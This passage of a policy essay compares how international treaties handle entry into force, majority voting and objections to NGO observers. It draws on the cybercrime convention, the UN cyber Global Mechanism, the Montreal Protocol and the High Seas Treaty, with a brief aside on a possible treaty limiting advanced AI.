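A landmine ban can do some good one country at a time. If Mozambique clears its minefields, fewer people there lose their legs, whatever China does. The Red Cross asked for a low threshold for this reason. But under a test ban, each nuclear power's restraint is worth little to the others unless they all hold back. The five departures suggest that the landmine ban had some of this problem too. Finland could do without mines while Russia seemed peaceful, but Russia had never joined the ban.

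Moving a treaty to a forum that decides by vote lets other states adopt it over one state's objection, but the objecting state can still refuse to join. Human Rights Watch cites the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) as a successful precedent for an autonomous weapons treaty. No nuclear-armed state has joined the TPNW, and Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) lists China, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan as still opposed. The treaty has not limited any state's arsenal so far, though supporters can reasonably hope that it will stigmatise nuclear weapons over time.

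An agreement to limit the most powerful AI systems would resemble the test ban more than the landmine ban, because companies in a few countries build those systems and each government would want to know that the others were bound. A majority vote could adopt such an agreement, but its drafters would face the same choice about how it enters into force. If ratification by any 50 states were enough, the treaty could take effect without the countries where the systems are built. A list of required states like the test ban's would give dozens of governments a veto.

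A short list would be safer than either, naming only the states whose absence would defeat the treaty's purpose and requiring a modest number of others to ratify. The drafters could also let the states that have ratified waive a missing ratification after some years, although a government that insisted on the list for its own protection would resist that. Whatever clause they chose, they could copy the test ban's preparatory commission and let signatories build the monitoring system before the treaty binds anyone. Unlike the drafters in 1996, they would also need to allow some form of inspection during that period, since computer code is likely to be harder to monitor from a distance than explosions that shake the ground.

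## UN cyber talks: who may object to an NGO

The UN General Assembly has started two sets of talks on computer security. One produced the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which requires states to outlaw certain computer crimes and help one another collect electronic evidence. The other, the Global Mechanism, deals with how governments should behave online. Both admit some NGOs automatically and other organisations "on a non-objection basis". In the cybercrime talks, the whole committee had the final say over an objection, but in the Global Mechanism, one state can keep an applicant out indefinitely. In 2026, states blocked more than half of the applicants to the Global Mechanism.

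### How the cybercrime committee got its rules

Russia proposed the cybercrime treaty in 2019. In May 2021 it submitted a draft resolution to the UN General Assembly on how the negotiating committee would work. Under the draft, the committee would have followed the Assembly's rules, under which a simple majority decides most questions. The Russian delegate said this meant that "no single delegation will be able to block the consensus", according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Outlining Terms for Negotiating Cybercrime Treaty*.

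Brazil proposed raising the threshold to two thirds. The EU, the United States and Switzerland supported the change, while China, Syria and Cuba spoke against it. The amendment passed by 88 votes to 42, with 32 abstentions. A two-thirds majority would have required 87 votes.

Russia insists on consensus in the autonomous weapons talks but wanted majority rule for a treaty it was sponsoring. European governments want votes as a last resort on climate and plastics, but asked for a higher threshold here because they distrusted Russia. Both sides seem to have chosen the rule based on how many votes they expected to get.

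The UN General Assembly set the final rule in resolution 75/282, *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2021). If the committee cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, it decides by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Before any such vote, the bureau must decide that every effort to reach consensus has been exhausted, and the chair must announce this.

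Britain objected that the Russian draft would let any single state veto an NGO. Nicaragua replied that the draft followed precedent, and China said the draft already showed "an open attitude". The Assembly adopted Britain's replacement wording by 82 votes to 33, with 43 abstentions. The amendment did not affect NGOs with ECOSOC consultative status, which the Russian draft already let in. For other organisations, under the British wording, the chair draws up a list in consultation with the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) and sends it to all states, which may object. The list then goes to the committee "for a final decision". A footnote lets any state ask for the general basis of an objection.

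An objection under these rules therefore leads to a debate, which the objector can lose. The committee approved a list of organisations, and UNODC still invites them to the committee's sessions.

### Iran's votes in August 2024

The committee failed to finish in February 2024 and met again in New York that summer, with 155 states attending. On 8 August the chair, Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki of Algeria, asked the committee to approve the text by consensus. Iran's delegate said there was no consensus on several articles.

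According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *(16th meeting) Reconvened concluding session of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2024), Mebarki responded by ruling that delegations could criticise the text and even deny that there was consensus, but the committee would still approve it without a vote unless someone formally requested a vote on a specific proposal. She then announced that the bureau had met at nine that morning and had already found that all efforts to reach consensus were exhausted. Iran's delegate said he had not predicted this.

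Delegates also had a clean text in all six official languages, which the secretariat had issued the day before. When the plastics committee met in Geneva a year later, it had neither a clean text nor a finding that consensus had failed.

Iran argued that the author of a disputed text should have to call the vote on it. Mebarki rejected this. She told Iran that it could challenge her ruling, propose a specific change, or state its objections and let the text through. Iran chose to propose deletions, one passage at a time. Infosecurity Magazine's *UN Adopts Controversial Cybercrime Treaty* reports seven rounds of voting, and *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) records that Iran lost every one. The first five went as follows, according to the transcript and the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024).

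| Passage Iran wanted to delete | To delete | To keep | Abstained | Two thirds of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(2), human rights clause | 23 | 102 | 26 | 84 |
| "and without right" in Article 14(1), child sexual abuse material | 44 | 98 | 11 | 95 |
| Article 14(3), permitted limits on that offence | 51 | 94 | 10 | 97 |
| "and without right" in Article 16(1), intimate images | 38 | 99 | 13 | 92 |
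| Article 16(3), legal age | 34 | 99 | 19 | 89 |

Article 6(2) states that nothing in the convention permits "suppression of human rights or fundamental freedoms". Russia, India and Egypt voted with Iran to delete it, and China abstained. The dispute over the phrase "without right" was less one-sided. Iran argued that nobody has a right to abuse children and that the phrase created a loophole. Supporters worried that without it, police and courts, which have to handle child abuse material as evidence, might be breaking the law.

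Iran never got much more than a third of the votes, so it would also have lost all five ballots under a simple majority. But the ruling on who had to call the vote may have saved Article 14(3), which lets a state limit the offence to material that shows a real person or visually depicts abuse. If its supporters had needed two thirds to keep it, as Iran's reading implied, their 94 votes would have been three short. The other four passages had enough support to survive under either reading.

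After the last vote, the committee approved the whole text without a vote, and the General Assembly did the same on 24 December 2024. The votes put Iran's dissent on record and delayed the other states by an afternoon.

### What the observers achieved

Eleven NGOs, companies and academic bodies spoke at that final session, among them Microsoft, Access Now and Human Rights Watch. Their influence on the text is hard to establish. A draft from January 2023 included an offence of spreading false information. Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* described it as a high risk to freedom of expression, but also noted that many states opposed it. The final text omits this offence and the other speech offences that Russia, China and Iran wanted. Just Security, a law and policy journal, mainly credits a coalition of democratic governments for this.

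Most observers did not get the treaty they wanted. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the final text "riddled with unresolved human rights issues" and urged states to reject it in the Assembly, but no state asked for a vote. According to Walker and Oliveira, most non-state participants feared that autocratic governments would use the treaty to obtain data for political repression.

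Some of the landmine campaign's own phrases appear in the finished treaty. The cyber groups took part in the debate, and the safeguards that survived did so because at least 94 governments voted for them each time. The groups' arguments may have swayed some of those governments, but there is no evidence of this in the records.

### No rules yet for the convention's own conference

The convention will have a conference of the parties once it enters into force. Under Article 57, as reproduced by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, that conference will adopt its own rules, including those on observers. The Assembly asked the committee to draft the rules, and the committee met in Vienna for five days in late January 2026 to do so.

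NGO access was the main obstacle. Ian Tennant of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research NGO that wants open access, describes two models under discussion. One would have given NGOs with ECOSOC status automatic access and let a broad range of others take part. The EU, other western states, Japan and some Latin American countries, including Colombia, favoured it. The African Group, Russia, Iran and North Korea supported the other, which required much stricter vetting. Its conditions included a minimum number of years in existence and a state-issued certificate about criminal records, according to Global Partners Digital's *Joint Civil Society Statement on the Draft Rules of Procedure* (2026). An NGO might struggle to get such a certificate from a government that dislikes it. The United States, which was still reviewing its position on the treaty, took no part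 in the discussions.

Under the draft, a single objection would send an application to the conference for a decision. The UN conventions on organised crime and corruption work the same way, as Global Partners Digital (2025) pointed out. Referral helps the applicant only if the conference can then vote, because if it must decide by consensus, the state that objected can block the application again.

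The draft stated that the conference would decide in accordance with Rule 60. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia called that reference "completely unacceptable" because a vote on an NGO would "trample on the rights of states". It argued that the conference should only note whether states agree. The Russian delegate added that Russia did not want to remove the whole rule on NGOs.

The new chair, Eduardo Paes Saboia of Brazil, told delegates that "we're not going to have a vote on this issue", although the same committee had voted repeatedly in 2024. Mexico proposed a compromise that would let NGOs attend only the public meetings of the conference and its subsidiary bodies, the working groups that handle technical detail. The conference could revisit any admission, and the rules would stress cooperation to discourage the "naming and shaming" of governments. Britain, New Zealand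 and Chile were willing to work from this text, but Russia preferred the chair's earlier version.

On the Friday, Saboia made a last attempt with a text that dropped the reference to Rule 60 and no longer required subsidiary bodies to meet in public by default. Egypt, speaking for the African Group, rejected it, according to the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting. Tennant explains that some governments would not accept any version that let NGOs into the subsidiary bodies.

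By then, the supporters of open access had conceded a lot. The chair's last text no longer guaranteed a vote on a disputed NGO, so a single state might have been able to keep one out indefinitely. Throughout the week, 39 NGOs, companies and academic bodies had attended under the 2021 rules, and there is no sign that they disrupted anything.

The next session runs from 18 to 29 January 2027, again in Vienna. Its formal subject is a protocol adding further crimes to the convention, which Russia has long wanted, but Saboia said the committee would have to settle the rules first. The deadlock therefore delays the protocol too, and governments that dislike the protocol have little reason to hurry. The treaty is also far from taking effect, with 96 signatures but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs (Propp 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). The conference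 does not have to meet until a year after the fortieth ratification takes effect, so the lack of rules still does little harm.

### The Global Mechanism: one objection is enough

The Global Mechanism replaced a temporary UN working group on state behaviour in cyberspace. The group's members agreed on the Mechanism's rules by consensus in 2025. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has published the rules on observers.

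NGOs with ECOSOC status only have to tell the secretariat that they want to attend. Other organisations apply during an annual window and describe their relevant work. If no state objects, they can attend the main sessions for the rest of a five-year cycle. They may speak in a dedicated segment. They may also speak after states if time allows and the chair agrees.

A state that objects to an NGO informs the chair, and may explain the general basis of its objection but does not have to. The chair passes on any information she receives, consults for up to three months, and then reports to the next main session. If there is consensus to admit the NGO, she can propose a decision. Otherwise, the consultations continue with no deadline. Consensus has to include the objecting state, so the NGO stays out until that state drops its objection.

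Under the 2021 cybercrime rules, other states could ask for the reason behind an objection, and the committee had the final decision. The Global Mechanism's members dropped both protections but kept a sentence encouraging states "to utilize the non-objection mechanism judiciously". In its July 2026 protest, the EU quoted the sentence as saying that states "should" do so, which is stronger than the agreed wording.

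*Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that states blocked 50 of 92 applicants in the first round, mostly without giving a reason. Russia alone objected to 43, and a handful of other states objected to additional applicants. Hakmeh and Kaspar both work with organisations that were among the 50. The *EU Statement* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, puts the count at 43 of the 70 that "applied within the procedure". A speaker for a UN youth group told the July session that states had objected to more than 60 organisations, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026).

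None of these sources explains the differences. The EU's wording suggests it left out 22 applicants, perhaps because they applied late or with incomplete papers. If so, states blocked seven of them. The EU may also have counted only Russia's objections, since Hakmeh and Kaspar attribute exactly 43 to Russia, but that would not explain its smaller number of applicants. The figure of 60 could be a count of objections, in which an organisation opposed by two states would appear twice.

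States blocked 61 per cent of applicants according to the EU and 54 per cent according to Hakmeh and Kaspar, so the differences between the counts do not change the result much. If Hakmeh and Kaspar are right, Russia objected to 86 per cent of the blocked organisations.

Those organisations included think tanks, universities, security companies and campaign groups from Europe, the Americas, Asia and Oceania. The EU named its own Institute for Security Studies, which had run training and side events for earlier UN talks. Objections also blocked Oxford Information Labs and Global Partners Digital, which coordinates many of the NGOs' joint statements.

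Some technical bodies did get in. When the chair opened the segment for observers on 22 July, 14 organisations had asked to speak, and each had four minutes. They included ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, and FIRST, an association of 874 teams that respond to cyberattacks. The Moscow State Institute of International Relations, which belongs to the Russian foreign ministry, also spoke and, like the Russian government, argued for binding treaties over voluntary norms.

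The timing also favoured the objectors. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, wrote to states about the objections on 1 June. If the three-month consultation began then, it ended on 1 September, more than five weeks after the session.

### The informal meetings

Objections apply only to formal meetings. The Global Mechanism also has two thematic groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping countries build their defences. Both are informal, and their mandate provides for technical experts and other outsiders to take part. They are due to first meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. López has set up a pool of experts to brief them.

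In the cyber talks, the rule that excludes observers covers only formal sessions, so excluded observers can still attend informal meetings. By contrast, observers were shut out when the plastics talks moved to informal meetings.

Blocked organisations can also send written comments for the mechanism's website, hold side events and join the chair's online consultations. The Association for Progressive Communications, or APC (2026), spoke at one of these consultations on 17 July, three days before the session opened. Governments can also put independent experts on their own delegations, as four did in the landmine talks.

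These channels are useful, but states negotiate in the main sessions. Hakmeh and Kaspar point out that comments have less effect once a text has taken shape. They also fear that states will start objecting to participants in the thematic groups. The rules don't provide for such objections, but a determined government could try to cause disputes there, as Russia has done over observers in the autonomous weapons talks.

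### Why governments object

Russia gave almost no reasons for its objections in 2026, so this account of its case relies mostly on what it and like-minded governments have said elsewhere. Their main argument is that the talks are between governments. In Vienna, Russia described the admission of an NGO as a matter for each state's "sovereign decisions". Opponents of access also wanted to limit what observers could talk about, especially criticism of governments. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that some states in New York defended the objections as a use of rules everyone had accepted and as a way to keep politics out of the discussion.

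Security and balance could provide more specific reasons to object to an NGO. The Global Mechanism discusses how states attack one another's networks, and some security companies trace attacks to particular governments, including Russia's, as a business. A government might not want such a company at the talks. Well-funded think tanks are also concentrated in rich western countries, so open admission could give western views more speaking time. The EU Institute for Security Studies is an EU agency, and Moscow may well have seen it as an extra seat for the EU.

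The excluded groups answer that many of them run or defend the networks under discussion. In Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), more than 30 organisations and experts argue that blocking them will hurt poorer states most, because wealthy governments can consult their own companies and researchers, while small delegations often rely on the outside experts present at the UN. The signatories accept that states have a right to object, but say that objections at this scale have become "a general bar to non-governmental participation".

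The argument about sovereignty is weaker than the one about balance, because observers cannot vote and the rules already reserve negotiation and decisions for states. It justifies limiting observers' speaking time, but not barring them from listening. Funding participants from developing countries, which the rules already encourage, could address the concern about balance, whereas excluding 50 organisations does not add any from Africa. The worry about politics could justify an objection to a group with a record of disrupting meetings, but without stated reasons, nobody can tell whether any of the 50 had such a record.

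### If it took a third of the room

Under Article 7(6) of the climate convention, a body that is qualified in the convention's subject and asks to attend may be admitted unless at least a third of the parties present object. A government that wants to keep an NGO out therefore needs others to object too.

All 193 UN members can take part in the Global Mechanism. If all of them had been present, excluding an organisation under the climate rule would have taken 65 objections. With 155 states in the room, as in New York in August 2024, it would have taken 52, and with 121, as in Vienna in January 2026, 41. Russia and the handful of others that objected were far fewer than any of these numbers. If there were six objecting states and all opposed the same applicant, they would have made up a third only in a room of 18 states or fewer. All 50 organisations would almost certainly have got in.

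The 2021 cybercrime rules would probably have admitted most of them too, if someone had been willing to call a vote. The best available evidence of how states would have divided is the Assembly's vote on Britain's amendment, which passed 82 to 33, a majority of more than two thirds.

A one-third rule would not protect an NGO from a large bloc. In a meeting of 155 states, 52 objections would exclude an organisation, and the African Group's 54 members would have 57 votes with Russia, Iran and North Korea. The 51 states that voted with Iran against Article 14(3) would have been one short. But the African Group's position in Vienna was about access to working groups, and its members might not all agree to object to a particular university or security company. Organising 52 objections also takes effort, and each government has to be willing to acknowledge its part, whereas a single state can block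 dozens of applicants by writing to the chair.

Open access also has drawbacks, as lobbyists showed at the first climate summit, but the chair there could keep them off the floor.

Governments that have come to rely on a one-state veto are unlikely to accept a one-third rule. The civil society statement from Vienna suggested a smaller change, letting an organisation take part provisionally while states discuss the objection. In the Global Mechanism, the applicant stays outside during the consultations, so an objector can keep it out by waiting. With provisional access, the objector would have to persuade other states to remove it.

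## Ozone and the high seas: majority decisions that bind every party

A government that loses a vote on the text of a treaty can still refuse to join it. Parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol gave up part of that freedom. The protocol controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. If consensus fails, two thirds of the parties can vote to phase out the controlled chemicals faster, and the new limits bind every party, including those that voted no. The High Seas Treaty, in force since January 2026, gives its parties a similar power to create protected areas in the ocean but lets an outvoted state opt out.

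### Adjustments and amendments

Under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol*, the parties must base any change to existing limits, called an adjustment, on an expert assessment. Under Article 6, they review their controls at least every four years and convene panels of experts a year beforehand. The secretariat must send any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that decides on it.

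At the meeting, the parties make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote of the parties present and voting, as long as it includes a majority of the developing parties voting and a majority of the developed ones. The UN Secretary-General notifies every government of the decision, which takes effect six months later unless it sets another date. Governments do not have to ratify the decision and cannot lodge an objection to it. A party that cannot accept it can only leave the protocol, on a year's notice.

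The parties can adjust limits only on chemicals that the protocol already lists. Adding a new group takes an amendment, which they can also adopt by a two-thirds vote but which binds only the states that ratify it. The latest example is the Kigali Amendment, agreed on 15 October 2016, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Companies adopted HFCs as replacements for CFCs because they do little harm to the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Government of Canada's official copy, *Amendement au Protocole de Montreal* (2016), shows how the parties added a new Article 2J on HFCs to the existing text. The amendment entered into force in January 2019 without China, which joined in 2021, or the United States, which joined in 2022.

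The parties used both procedures at their second and fourth meetings, according to the United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*. The adjustments they adopted in London in June 1990 took effect in March 1991. The amendment they adopted at the same meeting took effect in August 1992, and only for governments that had ratified it. Ratification can take much longer. The last parties to accept the 1999 Beijing amendment did so in 2014. Any treaty with technical limits, including an AI treaty that sets a computing threshold, could likewise use separate procedures to change its numbers and its scope.

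### From consumption to a double majority

Under the 1987 rules, a decision needed yes votes from two thirds of the parties voting, and those parties had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. It did not need a majority of each group. The consumption requirement protected the industrialised countries, which used most of the CFCs.

The first version of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* also required a weighted vote to weaken the treaty, with a higher threshold than for strengthening it. The treaty would cut CFCs to half of their 1986 level at the end of the 1990s, and the parties could cancel that cut only by a two-thirds majority representing two thirds of consumption. Countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore block a cancellation, while blocking a deeper cut took countries with more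 than half.

The London Amendment of 1990 replaced the consumption test with the double majority (text published by UNEP). China and India had stayed outside the protocol. Both expected to need many more refrigerators, and the old formula would have given them little weight in later decisions. The London meeting also set up a fund, paid for by developed countries, to cover the cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

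The protocol now has 198 parties, of which about 50 count as developed. If all of them voted, an adjustment would need about 132 yes votes, including about 26 from developed countries and 75 from developing ones. The 27 EU states could block it alone because they are more than half of the developed group, and so could a bloc of about 75 developing countries. Neither group can impose a schedule on the other, however large the overall majority. The United States accepted this formula for ozone in 1990 but refused it for climate finance in 1995.

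### What the parties did with the power

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists the adjustments the parties have adopted at seven meetings since 1990, the latest in 2018. The parties adopted all of them by consensus and have never used the double-majority vote for one.

The adjustments were nevertheless far-reaching. In London the parties cut the limit for the main CFCs to zero by 2000 and scheduled a review in 1992 to speed up the phase-out, according to a treaty compendium from the Marine Mammal Commission, a US government agency. At that review, in Copenhagen, they brought the date forward to 1996. The table compares the first limits for developed countries with the final ones. The protocol still allows small amounts for some essential uses.

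| Chemical | First limit | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs | half of 1986 level by 1998–99 | zero from 1996 |
| Halons (fire extinguishers) | 1986 level from 1992 | zero from 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | zero from 2000 | zero from 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | zero from 2005 | zero from 1996 |
| Methyl bromide (pesticide) | 1991 level from 1995 | zero from 2005 |

Deadlines for developing countries were later, usually by about ten years. In 2007 the parties used an adjustment to bring forward those countries' phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a transitional replacement for CFCs, by about a decade.

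The parties also used the adjustment procedure for technical corrections. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered methyl bromide's ozone-depleting potential from 0.7 to 0.6, so each tonne counts less towards a country's limit. An adjustment can also relax a limit. In 2018 the parties allowed small amounts of hydrochlorofluorocarbons for a few more uses, such as servicing existing fire-protection equipment.

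It is hard to tell how much the unused vote mattered. A government that opposed a faster schedule knew it might be outvoted, which gave it a reason to settle for a later date, an exemption or money. But the parties could also have voted on the Kigali Amendment, and they still took seven years to agree on it after Micronesia and Mauritius first proposed controlling HFCs in 2009. India and several Gulf states resisted for much of that time, and nobody forced a vote. This may be because an amendment, unlike a faster schedule, would not have bound them unless they ratified it.

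### The expert panels

Three panels supply the assessments. One reports on the state of the ozone layer, and another on how extra ultraviolet light affects health, crops and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel has the most direct influence on adjustments, because it reports which uses of a chemical have a workable substitute, what the substitute costs and how soon users could switch.

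That panel has about 20 members, and committees under it cover fields such as refrigeration, foams, fire protection and farm pesticides. Governments nominate members and the parties appoint them to the main panel, aiming for about half from developing countries. Many work for companies that make or use the chemicals, while others come from universities and government agencies. All are supposed to serve as individuals, without instructions from an employer or a government.

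Company engineers know whether a new coolant will ruin a compressor, which a diplomat can't easily find out. But they also have interests, since a firm that sells a substitute gains from a fast phase-out and one with an old factory gains from a slow one. The panel tries to manage this by having members disclose their interests and by mixing people from rival firms and countries. It gives technical options and leaves policy choices to governments.

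Article 2(9) makes the assessment the basis for an adjustment, so the parties cannot skip it. They refer to it in their decisions, for instance in the *Adjustments agreed at the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* of 1997. A government that called a cut impossible therefore had to argue against a report that engineers from the industry had helped to write.

### How much credit does the rule deserve?

The parties have phased out almost 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals they control. The adjustment procedure had a lot of help.

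Substitutes for CFCs were available and cheaper than many companies had feared. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, announced in March 1988 that it would phase out production, two years before the first adjustment. The US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that the health benefits of cutting CFCs would far exceed the costs even if the United States acted alone. Governments therefore needed little pressure to accept tighter limits.

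Trade measures kept countries in the treaty. Article 4 bans trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside the protocol, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. The fund, which has since approved more than $4 billion, removed most of developing countries' remaining reasons to refuse.

Substitutes, trade measures and funding would probably have ended most CFC use without any binding vote, but more slowly. The London and Copenhagen adjustments each took effect within ten months. If every government had needed to ratify them, some would have lagged, as they did with the Beijing Amendment, and companies would have faced different deadlines in different countries for years. The prospect of quick tightening also gave companies a reason to invest in substitutes early, so the voting rule may have helped make them cheap.

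The rule also depended on the trade measures. A majority can bind a reluctant state only as long as that state stays in the treaty, and leaving the Montreal Protocol would have cut a country off from most of the market for these chemicals. Without that deterrent, the majority would have had to be much more careful about what it imposed.

### The High Seas Treaty: voting with an opt-out

The high seas lie beyond any country's jurisdiction and, with the seabed below, make up nearly two thirds of the ocean. The treaty on their marine life took effect on 17 January 2026. It had 105 parties and 145 signatories by November, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *One Secretariat, Two Continents* (2026).

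One of the treaty's main purposes is to let the parties create marine protected areas, where they can restrict activities such as fishing. A party submits a proposal with a draft management plan. The secretariat publishes the proposal, a scientific body checks that it is complete, and governments, NGOs and others comment. After the scientific body assesses the revised version, the conference of the parties decides whether to create the area.

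Article 23 of the *Agreement under UN Convention on Law of the Sea* (UK government, 2023) sets out how the parties adopt a protected area. They try for consensus. If they fail, they must decide by a two-thirds vote that they have exhausted all efforts to reach it before they can adopt the area by three quarters of those present and voting. Other matters of substance need two thirds, except the budget, which needs three quarters. If 105 votes were cast, the thresholds would be as follows.

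| Decision | Yes votes needed | No votes that block |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus has failed | 70 | 36 |
| Protected area | 79 | 27 |
| Budget | 79 | 27 |
| Other matters of substance | 70 | 36 |
| Procedure | 53 | 53 |

The preliminary vote makes it only slightly harder to create a protected area. Opponents would need 36 votes to stop the meeting from declaring that consensus has failed, but only 27 to defeat the protected area itself. The preliminary vote matters mainly if some supporters of an area would rather keep talking. It also lets the parties themselves decide when consensus has failed, so no one can accuse the president of rushing them. In the cybercrime negotiations the bureau made that decision, and in the plastics talks the chair would make it.

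A protected area becomes binding on all parties 120 days after the meeting. During those 120 days, any party can opt out by objecting in writing, but it must give at least one of three reasons:

- the decision is inconsistent with the treaty or with the party's rights and duties under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea;
- the decision unjustifiably discriminates against it;
- it cannot practicably comply, after making all reasonable efforts to do so.

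The objecting party must, as far as practicable, take other measures with an equivalent effect. It must not undermine the decision unless doing so is essential to its rights and duties under the law of the sea, and it must report regularly on what it is doing instead. The objection lapses unless the party renews it every three years with an explanation. The secretariat warns the party 60 days before the objection lapses, and the decision becomes binding on that party 120 days after the lapse.

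Older opt-outs require much less. Under the whaling convention, a government can object to a decision without giving a reason and keep its objection forever. Norway still hunts whales commercially under its objection to the 1982 moratorium.

The High Seas Treaty's conditions are stricter on paper, but Article 23 does not name anyone to judge whether a reason is good enough. "Cannot practicably comply" could cover many situations, and a large fishing nation could probably give a plausible reason every three years. But it would have to defend its position in public each time, and a new government could end the objection by not renewing it.

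The French research institute IDDRI describes the opt-out as "reluctantly included". It is clearly weaker than the ozone rule, but the high seas treaty has no trade ban to keep unwilling states in, so a country with a large fishing fleet could stay outside and keep fishing. If the alternative is a state that accepts no protected areas, a party that objects to one is better for the ocean.

### Writing the conference rules

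Under the High Seas Treaty, the first conference of the parties must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, the same requirement that has kept the climate talks from adopting theirs. The treaty includes two protections against deadlock. The voting thresholds are in the treaty itself, so no party can remove the right to vote by refusing to agree on the rules. And until the conference adopts its own rules, those of the conference that negotiated the treaty apply. The financial rules, which the conference must also adopt by consensus, have no such fallback.

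A preparatory commission worked on the rules in three sessions and finished in New York on 2 April 2026. Only states that had signed or joined the treaty could take decisions. Russia had done neither, so it could speak but not block decisions. According to the United Nations transcript, it told the closing session that it would have dissociated itself from the consensus if it had been able to take part in decisions.

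The commission agreed on most of the rules, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 2 April 2026* (2026) lists reservations on seven. The draft repeats the treaty's voting thresholds. The arguments were about who counts towards them, who may observe and whether a single state could stop a protected area from being considered.

Some delegations wanted the rules to be amended only by consensus, and others by a simple majority, two thirds or four fifths. The draft requires consensus but allows amendment by a three-quarters vote if the president, after consulting the bureau, decides that consensus has failed. India and Saudi Arabia reserved their positions. India argued that the rule went beyond Article 47 of the treaty. But that article's general rule would let two thirds decide a matter of substance, so the draft arguably gives a minority more protection than the treaty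 does.

Japan, Argentina, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye objected to how the draft handles voting by regional organisations such as the EU. Several wanted to count votes only for member states that are present, an issue that also divides the plastics committee. Iceland answered that Article 64 of the treaty had settled the matter and that the treaty was not up for renegotiation.

Japan wanted any party to be able to request a secret ballot if ten others agreed, and called this a red line. The last draft left the provision out.

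A 2025 United Nations draft gave three options for how many of the parties present would have to object to keep out an observer: a third, a majority or two thirds. By March 2026 many delegations preferred a non-objection rule for NGOs, scientists and Indigenous Peoples, under which a single state could block an applicant, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026). Others replied that a one-state veto would breach Article 48, under which the rules on observers "shall not be unduly restrictive".

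Singapore brokered a two-step compromise. The secretariat circulates a list of applicants, and any party can remove a name by objecting to it. Other parties can ask for the general basis of the objection. At the conference, any party can then propose to restore the name, and a simple majority decides. If 105 parties voted, 53 could overrule the objector. The drafters borrowed this model from a UN committee preparing a treaty on crimes against humanity, which had agreed on the model that January.

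This is far more open than the UN's Global Mechanism on cyber issues, where an objection can last indefinitely, but less open than the climate rule, under which 35 of 105 parties would have to object to exclude anyone. An NGO would also have to find a government willing to speak up for it, and might have to pay for flights to New York before knowing whether it would be admitted. Türkiye reserved its position because it wanted a plain non-objection rule.

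**Disputed waters.** Article 18 of the treaty bars the conference from deciding on protected areas within a country's jurisdiction. Some governments wanted a rule, numbered 39 bis, to apply this limit. Under the earlier options, a state could stop the conference from considering a proposal by objecting in writing. The EU called this "a veto for a single state", according to the United Nations transcript of 26 March. A co-chair pointed out that the wording would also cover states outside the treaty, and that one state had already said it opposed all such protected areas on principle.

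The final draft is milder. A state can notify the secretariat of its concerns, and the conference can discuss the proposal but must not decide on it if it falls under Article 18. The draft does not specify who determines whether it does. The Philippines said the rule created no veto, while Argentina wanted it to be clear that the conference could not decide on a proposal that a state had objected to. On Argentina's reading, a single state could block a proposal by letter, which would otherwise take 27 votes. The conference can ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an advisory opinion on whether a proposal conforms with the treaty, unless the answer would involve a sovereignty dispute.

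As of early December 2026, the first conference has not met. It will run from 11 to 22 January 2027 in New York, opening six days before the treaty's one-year deadline. The parties will also choose where to base the secretariat. Belgium and Chile merged their bids in November, offering Valparaíso as the seat and Brussels for the meetings of the expert bodies, and China has offered Xiamen. *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* (Institute for Security Studies, 2026) warns that early procedural decisions "often lock in lasting effects".

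UNSW's *Financing the high seas* (2026) predicts that the financial rules will be among the hardest to settle. The parties disagree about what to do with members that fall behind on their payments and about whether the largest contributors should have their own seats on the finance committee.

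## Chemical weapons: the powers of a secretariat and its council

The staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspect factories, analyse samples and since 2018 have investigated who carried out chemical attacks in Syria, whereas the secretariat of the high seas treaty will mostly circulate papers and organise meetings. The OPCW implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans its 193 parties from making, keeping or using these weapons. The parties have declared 72,304 tonnes of them, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). In July 2023, inspectors verified the destruction of the last stockpiles that had been declared by then.

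The secretariat's work has also brought it into conflict with two powerful members, the United States in 2002 and Russia since 2018.

### Three organs and 41 seats

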